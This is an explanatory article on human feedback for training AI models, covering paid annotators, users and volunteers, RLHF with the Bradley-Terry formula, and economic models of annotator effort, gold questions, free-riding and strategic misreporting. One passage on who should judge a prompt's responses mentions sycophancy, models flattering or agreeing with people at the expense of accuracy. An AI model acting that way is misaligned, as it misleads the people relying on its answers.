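# Feedback for AI models from people with a stake in the result and from paid annotators

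## Who gives feedback to an AI model and what they stand to gain

In AI training, human feedback consists of people's judgements of a model's answers, which a developer then uses to change the model. Some of these people rate answers all day for an hourly wage and never use the finished product. Others use the product for their own work and occasionally choose the better of two answers shown side by side. It is unsettled whether the two groups give equally good feedback. In *Lecture 8* of a course on training language models, Lambert lists among the field's open questions how paid labelling compares with volunteer labelling and whether labels collected in a workplace also hold for end users.

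People who judge a model's outputs differ in whether they are paid for judging and whether they have a stake in the result. A person has a stake if they gain or lose something depending on how well the trained model later behaves. A judge can have pay, a stake, both or neither.

### From a choice to a trained model

A language model first trains on a huge amount of text, after which it mostly reproduces the patterns in that text, including harmful and biased ones. The dominant remedy, according to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), a paper on the role of annotators, is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model writes two answers to a prompt, such as a request for a short poem about a goldfish. A person picks the better answer, and the developer stores the prompt, both answers and the choice. Many such records make up the preference data.

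Developers ask people to choose between answers because telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one, as Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF. But the choice is relative, so if both answers are wrong, it shows only which one the judge found less wrong. It also leaves out how strongly the judge felt. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had its early annotators rate each preference on an eight-point scale, then reduced every rating to a win or loss for training.

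Next the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices. It takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the score. To connect scores with choices, developers commonly use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If answer A has the score rA and answer B has the score rB, then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(rA) / (exp(rA) + exp(rB))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the chance that a person prefers A is exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(1)), which is about 7.39 / 10.11, or 73%. The chance depends only on the gap between the scores, so scores of 12 and 11 would also give 73%, and equal scores give 50%.

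Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. In the example, a choice of A moves the two scores slightly further apart, while a choice of B moves them closer together by nearly three times as much. This is because less probable choices under the current scores produce larger corrections (the correction is 0.73 for B and 0.27 for A). A careless click on the worse answer can therefore change the reward model more than a careful click on the better one.

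The formula can also be used to simulate human choices. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), a reward model based on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored two answers, the formula turned the scores into the probability of choosing each one, and the simulated choice was drawn at random using those probabilities.

In the last step, the developer trains the original language model by trial and error. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The judges' habits, good and bad, affect the finished product through those scores. Some developers skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the judges' recorded choices, but the judges' work stays the same.

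Frontier training in 2026 still uses human preference data, along with automatic checks of correctness and AI judges that score answers against a rubric, a list of explicit criteria of the kind *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic still lists "preference selection" among its hired workers' tasks, but Lambert notes that the balance between human and AI judgements in the latest models is unknown.

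### The people who judge

Annotators are people paid to judge, label or write examples for a model. Many are crowdworkers, who take short tasks through an online marketplace. Anthropic engages its workers through what it calls data work platforms, and has them compare answers and test the models for safety.

Other annotators are experts on contract. Recruiters now advertise $400 an hour for attorneys who will teach and grade models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Most earn less and know little about the job they are doing. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026), a feature on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes a writer, under the pseudonym Katya, who joined a project at Mercor, a company that sells training data. Several hundred people on the project wrote sample questions, ideal answers and long lists of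 criteria for what made the answers ideal. Her managers referred only to "the client", and nobody told her whose model she was training or what the project was for.

Unpaid volunteers judge models on Arena, a public website where anyone can put a question to two models and vote for the better answer or declare a tie. Some take part because they want an answer to their question, and others presumably because they enjoy comparing models.

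Developers also judge their own systems. *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* (2026) reports a test of image generators in which the only judge was one of the paper's own authors, who compared the images for 30 prompts without pay. The comparisons were used for evaluation, not training, but they show that a judge can have a close stake in the result.

Users are by far the largest group. ChatGPT occasionally shows two answers to the same question and asks the user to pick one, and many products have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Image generators such as Midjourney offer several pictures and record which one the customer selects. OpenAI states in its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that it may train on people's interactions with ChatGPT and its coding product Codex, unless they opt out. The document also mentions data that OpenAI made with experienced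 professionals, so one model can draw on people with very different reasons for taking part.

| | Little or no stake in the model | A stake in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Paid for judging | Crowdworkers; experts on contract to an unnamed client | Developers who rate answers as part of a salaried job; annotators with an outcome bonus |
| Not paid for judging | Volunteers who rate answers out of curiosity or goodwill | Users who judge answers to their own questions; researchers who rate their own system for no fee |

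Real people fit these categories only roughly. A visitor to Arena with a pressing question is really a user. Katya had lost her work in content marketing to ChatGPT before Mercor hired her to train a model in it, so if anything she stood to lose from a good result. She still liked the job, which she found interesting and well paid. Users also have a larger stake in the answer they are reading than in any future model, because one click among millions will hardly change that model.

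An annotator with an outcome bonus is a mixed case, because the pay gives them a stake in the result. An outcome bonus depends on how well the model later performs. For example, an annotator might earn $20 for an hour of teaching, plus $10 if the trained model passes a test. A bonus for labels that pass inspection doesn't create the same stake, because it rewards the annotator for satisfying the inspector and gives them nothing to gain from a better model.

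### Effort, honesty and knowledge

The usual explanation for why a stake would improve feedback is effort. Reading two long answers properly and checking their facts takes the annotator's time, while the developer gets the benefit. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) assumes that annotators mean no harm. But annotators get tired or lack expertise, the company cannot see how carefully they work, and without some check they will drift into labelling at random to save effort. Someone who will have to live with the trained model has their own reason to keep reading.

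A stake in the result can also make feedback less honest. A person who cares how the model turns out may misreport their judgement to influence it, which is called strategic feedback. A shop owner, for example, might mark down every answer that recommends a competitor, however accurate. Liu and colleagues contrast their own annotators, who mislabel at random, with the annotators in Hao and Duan's earlier model, who deliberately misreport to pull the result towards their own interests. Random errors lower the reward model's confidence overall, while deliberate ones push its scores in the direction the annotator wants. Annotators who gain nothing from the model have no motive to do this, though they may still say whatever they think the inspector wants to hear.

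*Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) argues that users are the best judges of answers to their own questions because they know the subject and why they asked. Katya's second assignment at Mercor was to rate a chatbot's conversations with real users, many of them apparently people in Malaysia and Vietnam practising their English. She could judge whether the chatbot had followed instructions and whether its tone was suitable, but she could only guess whether the learners got the practice they wanted. Similarly, a lawyer paid $400 an hour to judge an answer to a stranger's legal question can be sure of the law but is less sure what the stranger needs.

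A person knows what they want from an answer because they asked the question, whether or not they care about the model. A paid annotator who writes their own prompts therefore has this knowledge too. Its value also depends on whose wishes count. Developers give annotators detailed instructions on how to weigh helpfulness, truth and harm. Most users have never read them, so a trained annotator may know better than any user what the developer wants. The person who asked is also not always the safest judge. Lambert mentions a question, prompted by the researcher John Schulman, of whether someone other than the prompt's author should compare the responses, to guard against sycophancy, the tendency of models to flatter people or agree with them at the expense of accuracy.

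It is hard to learn much from comparing groups of people who give feedback, because they differ in several ways at once. If users give better labels than crowdworkers, they may have read the answers more carefully because the result mattered to them, or they may have read just as carelessly but known what they meant by their questions. The two groups probably also judged answers to different questions. Companies inspect the work of the annotators they hire but cannot inspect users' feedback in the same way, so comparing paid with unpaid judges often also means comparing supervised with unsupervised ones.

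Even a complete record of one person's votes may not show how carefully they voted. Cai and Li give the example of a user who compares two models and votes for model A 60% of the time. The user may be fully careful, with A giving the better answer in 60% of cases. Or A may be better every time, while the user pays attention to one comparison in five and votes at random on the rest, which also comes to 60% (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5). On a scale from 0 for random votes to 1 for full care, the user's attentiveness would be 1 in the first case and 0.2 in the second. To tell the two cases apart, Cai and Li need outside information, such as a few dozen comparisons that engineers or language experts have labelled.

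Experiments can separate the effects of stake and knowledge more clearly, because researchers can change one at a time. They can promise a random half of a group of paid strangers a bonus that depends on the outcome, which adds a stake without changing who the people are. To test the effect of knowledge, they can give the same pair of answers to the person who asked the question and to someone else paid the same wage.

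### Measuring the quality of feedback

Any such comparison needs a measure of good feedback, which is hard to find for preferences. Some tasks have right answers. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that the language model Mellum 2 was trained without RLHF in its reinforcement learning because a program could check the answer to every training prompt. No program can check which of two poems about a goldfish is better. If 60% of careful readers prefer the first poem, the other 40% have not made a mistake, and Liu and colleagues therefore treat a label as a random draw from the preferences of a whole population. A single vote for the less popular poem doesn't show that an annotator is bad. Researchers use four measures, each of which misses something.

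The most direct measure of an annotator's reliability is accuracy on gold questions, which are tasks with a known answer that the developer mixes in with the ordinary ones. An annotator who prefers "7 × 8 = 54" to "7 × 8 = 56" either did not read the answers or cannot do the multiplication. But gold questions work only where a known answer exists, and an annotator who is careful with arithmetic may still be careless with poems. Cai and Li also point out that developers cannot use gold questions to check ordinary users, because users choose their own questions.

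Researchers can measure agreement, or how often two judges give the same label, without knowing the correct answer. They often report it as kappa, which subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce. If two judges agree on 75% of comparisons and coin tossing would have made them agree on 50%, kappa is (0.75 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.5. Low agreement may reflect honest differences in taste, while annotators can reach perfect agreement through a shared shortcut, such as always picking the longer answer when they are tired.

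Liu and colleagues favour a self-consistency check, in which the developer shows an annotator the same comparison twice, without warning, and compares the two answers. This allows for differences in taste, since each annotator is measured only against themselves. The check detects random answering well but reveals little about honesty or knowledge, because someone who deliberately misreports or has misunderstood what the user wanted can still answer consistently.

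The last measure is the performance of the trained model, which is what everyone cares about and what an outcome bonus would have to reward. In commercial practice, it is close to useless for judging individual annotators. Developers train on the pooled labels of many annotators and score the result on dozens of tests, so Liu and colleagues call it a delayed and noisy proxy for any one person's effort. Lambert describes a typical purchase of preference data as lasting six weeks, with the buyer hoping to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week. By then the early labels are a month old, and the buyer can't tell which annotators produced any improvement.

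## What economic models predict about effort

A developer who can't trace a model's performance back to individual annotators has to base pay on something else. Hourly wages and piece rates are the simplest choices, but under either one an annotator who answers at random earns at least as much as a careful one, for less work. Economists call this moral hazard, a problem that arises when effort is burdensome to the person who makes it and hidden from the person who benefits. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) distinguishes it from adverse selection, in which the employer can't tell what kind of worker it has hired. Hiring an annotator who doesn't know enough law to judge a legal answer is an example of adverse selection. If the annotator knows the law but doesn't read the answer, the problem is moral hazard, and only in this case would trying harder be enough to improve the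 work.

In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues analyse preference labelling with a principal-agent model, the standard economic model of a principal who pays an agent for work the principal cannot watch. Here the company is the principal and the annotator is the agent.

### The annotator's choice and the company's

The company moves first and announces how it will pay. The annotator then chooses their attentiveness, written η, which is the chance that they read any given comparison carefully instead of flipping a coin. Finally the company inspects n of the labels and pays according to the result. Each side wants to make its own utility as large as possible:

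Annotator's utility = G(w) − E(η)

Company's utility = μ(η) − w

Here w is the payment, G(w) is its value to the annotator, E(η) is the burden of the effort, and μ(η) is the value of the label quality to the company. Liu and colleagues assume that each extra dollar is worth a little less to the annotator than the one before. This makes the annotator risk-averse, so they would prefer a certain $10 to a coin toss between nothing and $20. The paper also assumes that each further increase in attentiveness is at least as burdensome as the last, and that the company gains less from each further improvement. The annotator can turn down the contract, so it has to be at least as good for them as their next-best use of the time.

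If the company could see η, it would specify the level it wanted and pay a flat wage just high enough for the annotator to accept. It usually wouldn't ask for perfect care. With the functions Liu and colleagues use in their simulations, the best level is about 0.94, because the last few points of care would add more to the wage than to the value of the labels. This is the benchmark for real contracts, in which the company sees only the inspected labels and the annotator chooses η in their own interest.

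Using a single η for the whole batch is a strong simplification, because annotators get tired and may read the short answers but skip the long ones. The assumption that careless people choose at random matters even more, as the comparison of inspection methods shows.

### Expert review and self-consistency checks

The company can inspect a label by asking an expert to judge the same comparison and seeing whether the two agree. It can also run a self-consistency check and see whether the annotator's two answers agree. In both cases, the chance of a match is

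(1 + cη) / 2

where c describes how informative the inspection is. A coin-flipper matches half the time whatever c is. The larger c is, the more often a careful annotator matches, and the easier it is to tell the two apart.

For expert review, c depends on how much careful readers agree on which answer is better. If 90% of them prefer the first answer and the expert is a typical careful reader, c is 4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.64, and a fully careful annotator matches the expert 82% of the time. If the split is only 60 to 40, as it might be for two poems, c falls to 0.04 and the careful annotator matches the expert 52% of the time, compared with 50% for an annotator who flips a coin.

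For a self-consistency check, c is 1 − δ, where δ is the chance that even a careful annotator guesses when the comparison is repeated. If δ is 0.02, a fully careful annotator repeats their answer 99% of the time, no matter how much other people disagree.

Liu and colleagues calculated how many labels an expert would have to inspect to tell a fully careful annotator from a less careful one. On three public preference datasets, the expert would have to inspect between 100 and 500 labels, even under assumptions that favour the expert. The number was much smaller on a fourth dataset, where most comparisons had a clear winner. An annotator might produce 1,000 labels a week, so a weekly review would mean rechecking a few hundred labels per person. A company with enough experts to do that could have them do the labelling instead, but it would then need a way to check the experts.

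The case for self-consistency depends on δ being small, and Liu and colleagues chose their values of δ instead of measuring them. This probably doesn't defeat the case, because even at δ = 0.2, c is 0.8, which beats expert review on a 90-to-10 comparison. The assumption that lazy annotators flip coins is a bigger problem. Annotators can be perfectly consistent without reading the answers if they always pick the longer one or remember what they clicked last time. Once pay depends on consistency, a lazy annotator has a good reason to use a rule of thumb instead of choosing at random. The company then gets systematically biased labels that score perfectly on the consistency check.

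### All-or-nothing bonuses and linear pay

An all-or-nothing bonus adds a fixed sum to the annotator's base wage if enough of the inspected labels pass, while linear pay rises in proportion to the share that pass. Both fall short of the ideal because a careful annotator sometimes does badly on the inspected labels by chance, and someone who dislikes risk will want extra money for taking that chance. Liu and colleagues show that the company's shortfall is roughly proportional to the variance of the payment, and inspecting more labels reduces that variance.

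They find that, for large n, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to

1 / (I·n) with linear pay

1 / √(I·n·log n) with an all-or-nothing bonus

where I is the Fisher information, a measure of how much one inspected label reveals about a small change in attentiveness. If the company goes from inspecting 100 labels to inspecting 400, the shortfall under linear pay falls to a quarter of what it was, and the shortfall under a bonus falls to about 44%. If it goes from 100 to 10,000, the figures are 1% and about 7%.

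Bonuses do worse than linear pay because annotators adjust their effort to the pass mark. An annotator who is certain to pass can work less carefully, and will do so until the risk of losing the bonus outweighs the effort saved, so some risk always remains. If attentiveness were fixed, extra inspections would quickly make it almost impossible for a careful annotator to fail through bad luck. Linear pay has no pass mark, and its variance falls steadily as the average covers more labels. No contract can make the shortfall shrink at a faster rate than linear pay does.

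This result depends on annotators being able to reduce their effort by small amounts. Liu and colleagues contrast it with earlier work by Frick, Iijima and Ishii, in which the worker chooses from a few effort levels, such as careful or careless. The shortfall under a bonus shrinks exponentially there, because the company only has to distinguish a few clearly different types of behaviour. People can be slightly less careful than they were yesterday, so the slower rate seems more realistic.

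For these inspections, I is c² / (1 − c²η²). At an attentiveness of 0.94, a repeated comparison with δ = 0.02 has an I of about 6.3. An expert check has an I of about 0.64 on a 90-to-10 comparison and 0.0016 on a 60-to-40 one. Under linear pay, one repeated comparison is therefore equivalent to about ten expert checks where people mostly agree, and to about 4,000 where they don't. A company that collects opinions on poems would gain far more from changing its inspection method than its pay scheme.

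The formulas give the rate at which the shortfall shrinks but not its size, so they don't show which contract is better when a company inspects only 20 labels. The shortfall arises only when annotators are risk-averse. If an annotator cares only about average pay, a linear contract with a single inspected label can produce the ideal level of care. But the base wage in such a contract can be negative, in which case the annotator would have to hand over a deposit before starting and earn it back by passing inspections. Most crowdworkers would presumably refuse.

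### Gold questions

Neither of these inspections needs an answer key. In a follow-up, *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) show that when annotators must pass a test made of gold questions, an all-or-nothing bonus shrinks the shortfall at the same slow rate, 1 / √(n·log n). This holds for a broad class of tests, including those that grade written answers on a scale and those that count matches. They also give a reason to prefer a pass mark despite the slower rate, which is that it lets the company predict roughly how attentive annotators will be. Linear pay does not guarantee this.

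Suppose a company hides 20 two-option gold questions in a batch of labels and pays a $5 bonus to anyone who gets at least 15 right. A careful annotator who is right 90% of the time has a 99% chance of passing, compared with 2% for a guesser. Being careful therefore raises the expected bonus by about $4.84.

| How often a careful annotator matches the key | Pass mark | Careful annotator passes | Guesser passes | Reward for care |
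|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 15 of 20 | 0.99 | 0.02 | $4.84 |
| 70% | 15 of 20 | 0.42 | 0.02 | $1.98 |
| 70% | 13 of 20 | 0.77 | 0.13 | $3.20 |

If the questions are contested preferences, careful people might match the key only 70% of the time. Their chance of passing would then be 0.42, and the reward for care would fall to $1.98. If working carefully through the batch takes $3 more of the annotator's time than guessing, the same person would sensibly read the arithmetic answers but guess at the poems, where the bonus is too small to justify the extra time. Lowering the pass mark to 13 raises the reward for care to $3.20, but the company then pays the bonus to about one guesser in eight.

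Annotators in the example can also gain by being careless on some comparisons. Suppose the $3 cost is spread evenly across the comparisons, so that being careless on one in eight saves about $0.38. An annotator who does this on the 90% questions lowers their accuracy to 85% and their chance of passing to 0.93, which costs them $0.28 in expected bonus, less than they save. Being careless on a second comparison in eight would save another $0.38 but cost $0.64, so they stop there, and the company gets about seven-eighths of the care it pays for.

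Liu and colleagues conclude from their analysis that gold questions should have answers that are certain and should look like all the other questions, so that annotators can't save their effort for the test. They suggest choosing comparisons on which an existing reward model is very confident, and perhaps having human experts filter the list. On most of the six datasets they tried, the reward model matched the recorded preference more than 90% of the time on the tenth of comparisons where it was most confident. They recommend a few dozen to a hundred gold questions, since annotators can more easily defeat a small set.

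They then tried the rules on 90 people from Prolific, a marketplace for paid study participants. Each person made nine comparisons, judging which of two answers was safer. Two of these were gold questions, and getting both right earned a bonus worth half the base payment. For 45 people, the gold questions looked like the rest. The other 45 saw the same two questions with an added line telling them which response to select, a common attention check in surveys. In the first group, people who got both gold questions right were 92.2% accurate on the other seven comparisons, and those who missed at least one were 81.1% accurate. In the second group, the figures were 90.3% and 83.3%.

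The natural-looking questions separated careful people from careless ones by 11 points, compared with 7 for the attention checks. That fits the theory, but with 45 people in each group and seven scored comparisons per person, the four-point difference could easily be chance. Because everyone was offered the same bonus, the experiment only helps show which questions best identify careful annotators. Measuring whether a bonus makes people more careful would require varying the pay.

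If a bonus depends on comparisons with certain answers, those comparisons stand out in a dataset full of close calls because they are easy. An annotator who notices this can read the easy comparisons, guess at the hard ones and still collect the bonus, even though the company most needs a human opinion on the hard ones.

### Annotators who have an AI assistant

Many labelling platforms now show annotators a suggested answer from an AI model and ask them to correct it. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) shows that paying annotators for accuracy stops motivating effort as the model improves, because an annotator who accepts every suggestion is nearly always right.

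Suppose that checking a suggestion properly takes $0.60 of the annotator's time and catches every mistake. If the assistant is wrong one time in ten, checking raises the chance of a correct label by ten percentage points, so the company must pay at least $6 per correct label to make checking worthwhile. If the assistant is wrong one time in a hundred, the minimum is $60. Yin and colleagues prove that the required payment rises in this way, as mistakes become rarer, under any payment rule based only on accuracy. The result covers ordinary gold questions and bonuses for agreeing with other annotators, although more elaborate rules might let the cost grow more slowly.

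One way to keep annotators checking an AI assistant's suggestions is to plant wrong ones in a random share of tasks and pay a bonus for correcting them. If 5% of tasks contain a planted error and each correction earns $12, annotators who check earn an average bonus of $0.60 per task, however good the assistant is. The planted errors should resemble the assistant's real ones so that annotators can't tell them apart.

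This raises a doubt about letting a reward model choose the gold questions. The comparisons one AI model is most confident about are presumably the ones another is most likely to get right, so an annotator who pasted every comparison into a chatbot might pass the test easily. Planted errors would help only where the company knows the right answer, so they can't be used to check annotators' work on the poems either.

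Economists have also designed payments for cases with no answer key. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists output agreement and Bayesian truth serum among the older methods that use payments to draw out truthful opinions. Output agreement, the simplest, pays two annotators when they independently give the same label. When careful people split 60 to 40 on a comparison, two of them agree only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), so care earns as little extra pay as it does under expert review.

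### A stake shared among many teachers

In all these contracts, the annotator cares about the payment and not about the trained model. The opposite case is an unpaid teacher who will use the model afterwards. Suppose a careful label takes $0.60 worth of the teacher's time, and a model trained entirely on careful labels is worth $600 more to them than one trained on coin flips. Suppose also that the value rises in proportion to the share of careful labels.

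If the model learns from 500 labels and the teacher supplies them all, each careful label returns $600 / 500, or $1.20. That is twice its $0.60 cost in time, so it is worth the teacher's time to read carefully, even though nobody is paying or checking. If the same 500 labels are part of a pool of 100,000, each one returns $600 / 100,000, or $0.006. The teacher would spend $300 of time on careful labelling and get back $3. The break-even point is a pool of 1,000 labels. In a larger pool, the stake alone doesn't justify the effort, however many labels the teacher supplies.

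Careful labels are still worth making for the group as a whole. If 200 teachers supply 500 labels each and all of them will use the model, a careful label is worth $0.006 to each teacher and $1.20 to the group. If everyone is careful, each teacher gains $600 at a cost of $300. But each would do even better by guessing while the other 199 are careful. If they all reason this way, the model learns from random guesses and nobody gains anything.

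This is the free-rider problem that Holmstrom (1982) analysed in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, for workers who produce something together and can't see one another's effort. Holmstrom proved that if the team divides up exactly what it produces, no way of dividing it will lead everyone to make the efficient amount of effort. Border (2004) explains why in a set of lecture notes, *Moral hazard in teams*. When output falls, nobody can tell who slacked, so the only way to deter slacking is to cut each person's pay by at least as much as they could save by slacking. Suppose there are two partners, and an hour of either partner's work produces $20 and costs that partner $19 in effort. To keep both working, each one's pay must fall by at least $19 whenever output falls by $20. The cuts would total at least $38, but a team that shares out exactly what it produces has only $20 less to share.

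One person's use of a language model takes nothing away from another's, so each of the 200 teachers gets the full $600 rather than a share of a fixed sum. The incentive to take care still fails, as it does when people divide a fixed sum, because each person supplies all of their own effort but receives only a small part of the benefit from it.

In Holmstrom's theory, a team can overcome slacking if someone outside it can pay out less than the team produces. Border gives a simple scheme: every member receives a bonus larger than their cost of effort if output reaches the efficient level, and nothing otherwise. Anyone who slacked would lose the bonus along with everyone else, so nobody gains by it. The same scheme could apply to a crowd of annotators, but it would be hopeless for a large language model because the company would have to detect a few hundred careless labels among 100,000 from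 their effect on noisy test scores. An annotator who expected others to slack would also have no reason to try, since one person's care couldn't secure the bonus. Outcome bonuses make much more sense for someone who trains a model alone.

Holmstrom concluded that firms whose owners are partly separate from the workers have an advantage over partnerships. The same reasoning favours a company with paid annotators over a community of users who train a model for themselves. The company can inspect each annotator separately, so its incentives don't weaken as the pool grows. With the odds from the gold-question example, a bonus of about $310 makes careful work on 500 labels at $0.60 each a better choice than guessing, whether the pool contains 500 labels or 100,000. For 200 annotators, the company would pay about $62,000 for labels worth $120,000 to the users. Some annotators would still put in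 less effort near the pass mark. The calculation also needs questions with clear answers, and the company loses much of its advantage without them.

### What the linear assumption leaves out

The $1.20 and $0.006 figures assume that every careful label is worth the same. Liu and colleagues instead assume diminishing returns, based on experiments with models trained on noisy data. If the $600 grows with the square root of the share of careful labels, a teacher working alone gets about $27 from the first careful label and only $0.60 from the five-hundredth, which just covers its cost. In the pool of 100,000, the first careful label from anyone is worth $1.90 to the teacher, but after three, the next is worth less than $0.60. Diminishing returns therefore change the figures considerably for someone training their own model, but give contributors to a shared model little more reason to label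 carefully.

The model also learns different things from different labels. Suppose our teacher speaks Welsh, the whole $600 depends on how well the model handles Welsh, and the pool of 100,000 contains only 800 Welsh comparisons. Each careful label then returns $0.75, which makes the effort worthwhile again. A stake should work best for people with unusual needs, because few others can give the same feedback.

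The effort needed to judge an answer carefully also varies. A paid annotator reads the answer only to judge it. A user who asked the question would read it anyway, so an honest click may take a second or two, rather than $0.60 worth of time. If that extra time is worth less than $0.006, even the diluted stake is enough to justify the effort. The saving is smaller when a product shows two answers side by side, because the user may have what they need after reading one.

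The biggest omission from these models is intrinsic motivation, the satisfaction people get from the work itself. In the principal-agent model, the annotator's utility depends only on money and effort, and Liu and colleagues assume that more care always takes more effort. Such an annotator would never volunteer to compare models on Arena out of curiosity, or feel bad about cheating an employer who can't catch them. A term for enjoyment or conscience is easy to add. If labeling an item properly takes effort that an annotator values at $0.60 but gives them $0.70 worth of satisfaction, they will do it for nothing. Only experiments can show how large the term is and whether it survives once money is involved. Intrinsic motivation would have one advantage over a stake in the result, because the pleasure of doing a job well doesn't shrink when 100,000 other labels go into the same pool.

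## What economic models predict about honesty

People who read every answer carefully can still misreport what they think. Whether someone with a stake in the result tells the truth depends on how closely their wishes match those of the trainer (whoever decides what the model should learn).

### When teacher and learner share a goal

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes what is now often called an assistance game, in which a person and a robot receive the same reward but only the person knows what earns it. The person can't gain by misleading the robot, because the robot's mistakes lower the reward for both equally. The person gains by teaching it well, even without being paid to.

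In one example, the person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to the person and a staple 0.51. A person who ignored the robot would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. But the robot would then infer that the person prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore loses the person 0.02 on their own items but gains them 4.1 on the robot's.

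This feedback is strategic, since the person hides a slight preference for staples, but it moves the robot towards what both of them want by showing that the person values the two items almost equally. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations of a robot learning to cross a grid, where demonstrations designed to teach worked better than demonstrations that collected the most reward. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) relaxed the assumption that the person is perfectly rational, and teaching still emerged in larger versions of the game.

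The game fits the case of someone training an assistant for their own use well, but it fits a shared model badly because the users want different things from it.

### When their interests differ

Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) is the standard analysis of cheap talk between a sender and a receiver whose interests partly agree. In cheap talk, the receiver can't check the messages, and sending them doesn't directly change either party's payoff.

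Suppose a doctor tells a developer how strongly a chatbot should warn people about various drugs, on a scale from 0 to 10. The developer wants each warning to match the drug's true risk, which only the doctor knows. The doctor always wants the warning one point stronger than that. If the developer used the doctor's numbers unchanged, the doctor would add a point to each. A developer who expected this would subtract a point, so the doctor would add two, and soon the developer could learn nothing from the numbers.

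Vaguer messages can still be believable. If every level of risk is equally likely and both sides' losses grow with the square of the error, the doctor can credibly say only whether the risk is below or above 3. The developer responds with a warning of 1.5 or 6.5. When the risk is exactly 3, the doctor would like a warning of 4, halfway between the two, and so gains nothing by lying. Three messages would be believable if the doctor wanted a warning only half a point higher than the developer did, and none would be if the difference were 2.5 points or more.

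A stake therefore supports honest feedback only as far as the two sides agree, and a finer rating scale may be useless. When the two sides differ by one point, the doctor could tell the developer as much with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down as with a number.

### Averages and medians

When many people give feedback, the trainer has to combine it, and the method affects who gains by lying. Suppose five users rate how formal a shared model should be on a ten-point scale. Four want 5 and say so, while the fifth wants 7. If the trainer averages the ratings and the fifth user is honest, the result is (4 × 5 + 7) / 5, or 5.4. If the fifth user reports 10 instead, the average is 6, which is closer to what they want.

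The other four can retaliate. If three of them report 4 and one reports 3, the average goes back to 5. The model is then as formal as the majority wanted, but all five reports are false. A developer who looked at the data would see a sharp split between users whose actual preferences differ by two points.

If the trainer takes the median, the middle report when all five are in order, the fifth user gains nothing by exaggerating, because the median is 5 whether they report 7 or 10. Moulin showed in 1980 that this holds more generally, provided each person has one favourite point and likes results less the further they are from it. Someone who wants a result above the median can move it only by reporting a number below it, which moves the result further from what they want.

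The median is hard to manipulate because it ignores how far away the other reports are, but this is also a drawback. If three users want a formality of 5 and two want 9, the median is 5 and the average is 6.6. The two users' wishes have no effect on the median, even if formality matters far more to them than to the other three. The median also wastes information when everyone is honest and wants the same thing, and their reports differ only through bell-shaped random error. In that case, the median of 100 reports is about as precise as the average of 64.

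### How one person can steer a reward model

Preference data contains choices instead of numbers, but labellers, paid or unpaid, can still exaggerate a preference by choosing the answer they prefer too consistently. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, someone who sees a one-point gap between two answers would choose the better one 73% of the time. If they choose it 99% of the time, they appear to see a gap of 4.6 points.

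Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study labellers who may misreport their preferences to influence the model. Each labeller judges a fixed set of comparisons and values an answer by a weighted sum of its features, such as brevity and warmth. Labellers can choose honestly, according to their true weights, or misreport by choosing as if they had different ones. They all care how the finished model behaves, and the trainer wants to maximise their average benefit. A training method is strategyproof if no labeller can do better by misreporting, whatever the others do.

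A small example shows that an existing method fails this test. One labeller cares only about brevity and another only about warmth. The model can adopt style A, which has 0.5 of each, or style B, which has 0.75 of brevity and no warmth. With honest labels, A is worth 1 in total and B is worth 0.75, so the trainer chooses A and the first labeller gets 0.5. But if the first labeller pretends to dislike warmth as much as the second likes it, their labels on warmth cancel out. A is then worth 0.5 and B is still worth 0.75, so the trainer chooses B and the first labeller gets 0.75. This labeller loses nothing by lying about warmth, because they don't care about it.

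Labellers can also manipulate methods that protect the worst-off labeller. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that under MaxMin-RLHF, which trains the model to suit whoever benefits least, a labeller can gain by seeming badly off under the style they want to avoid.

One dishonest labeller can wipe out almost all of the group's benefit. Suppose 100 labellers each get 1 point of benefit from style A, and one more labeller gets nothing from A and 0.01 from style B. If that person labels as though B were worth slightly more than 100 points to them, the trainer chooses B and the group gets 0.01 points instead of 100. This is a worst case, in which the honest labellers all care mildly and the trainer allows one person to appear to care a hundred times as much. A cap on how strongly anyone can appear to care would limit the harm, but it would also understate the preferences of people who really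 do care that much.

### The price of preventing manipulation

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with k labellers, any strategyproof method in some cases achieves no more than 1/k of the best possible benefit, even with unlimited data. The proof relies on a theorem from the 1970s by Gibbard and Satterthwaite. They showed that when there are at least three possible outcomes, the only voting rules that nobody can manipulate are those that always follow one particular voter or can never produce more than two of the outcomes. A trainer who always follows one labeller gives nobody a reason to lie, but may ignore what all the other labellers want.

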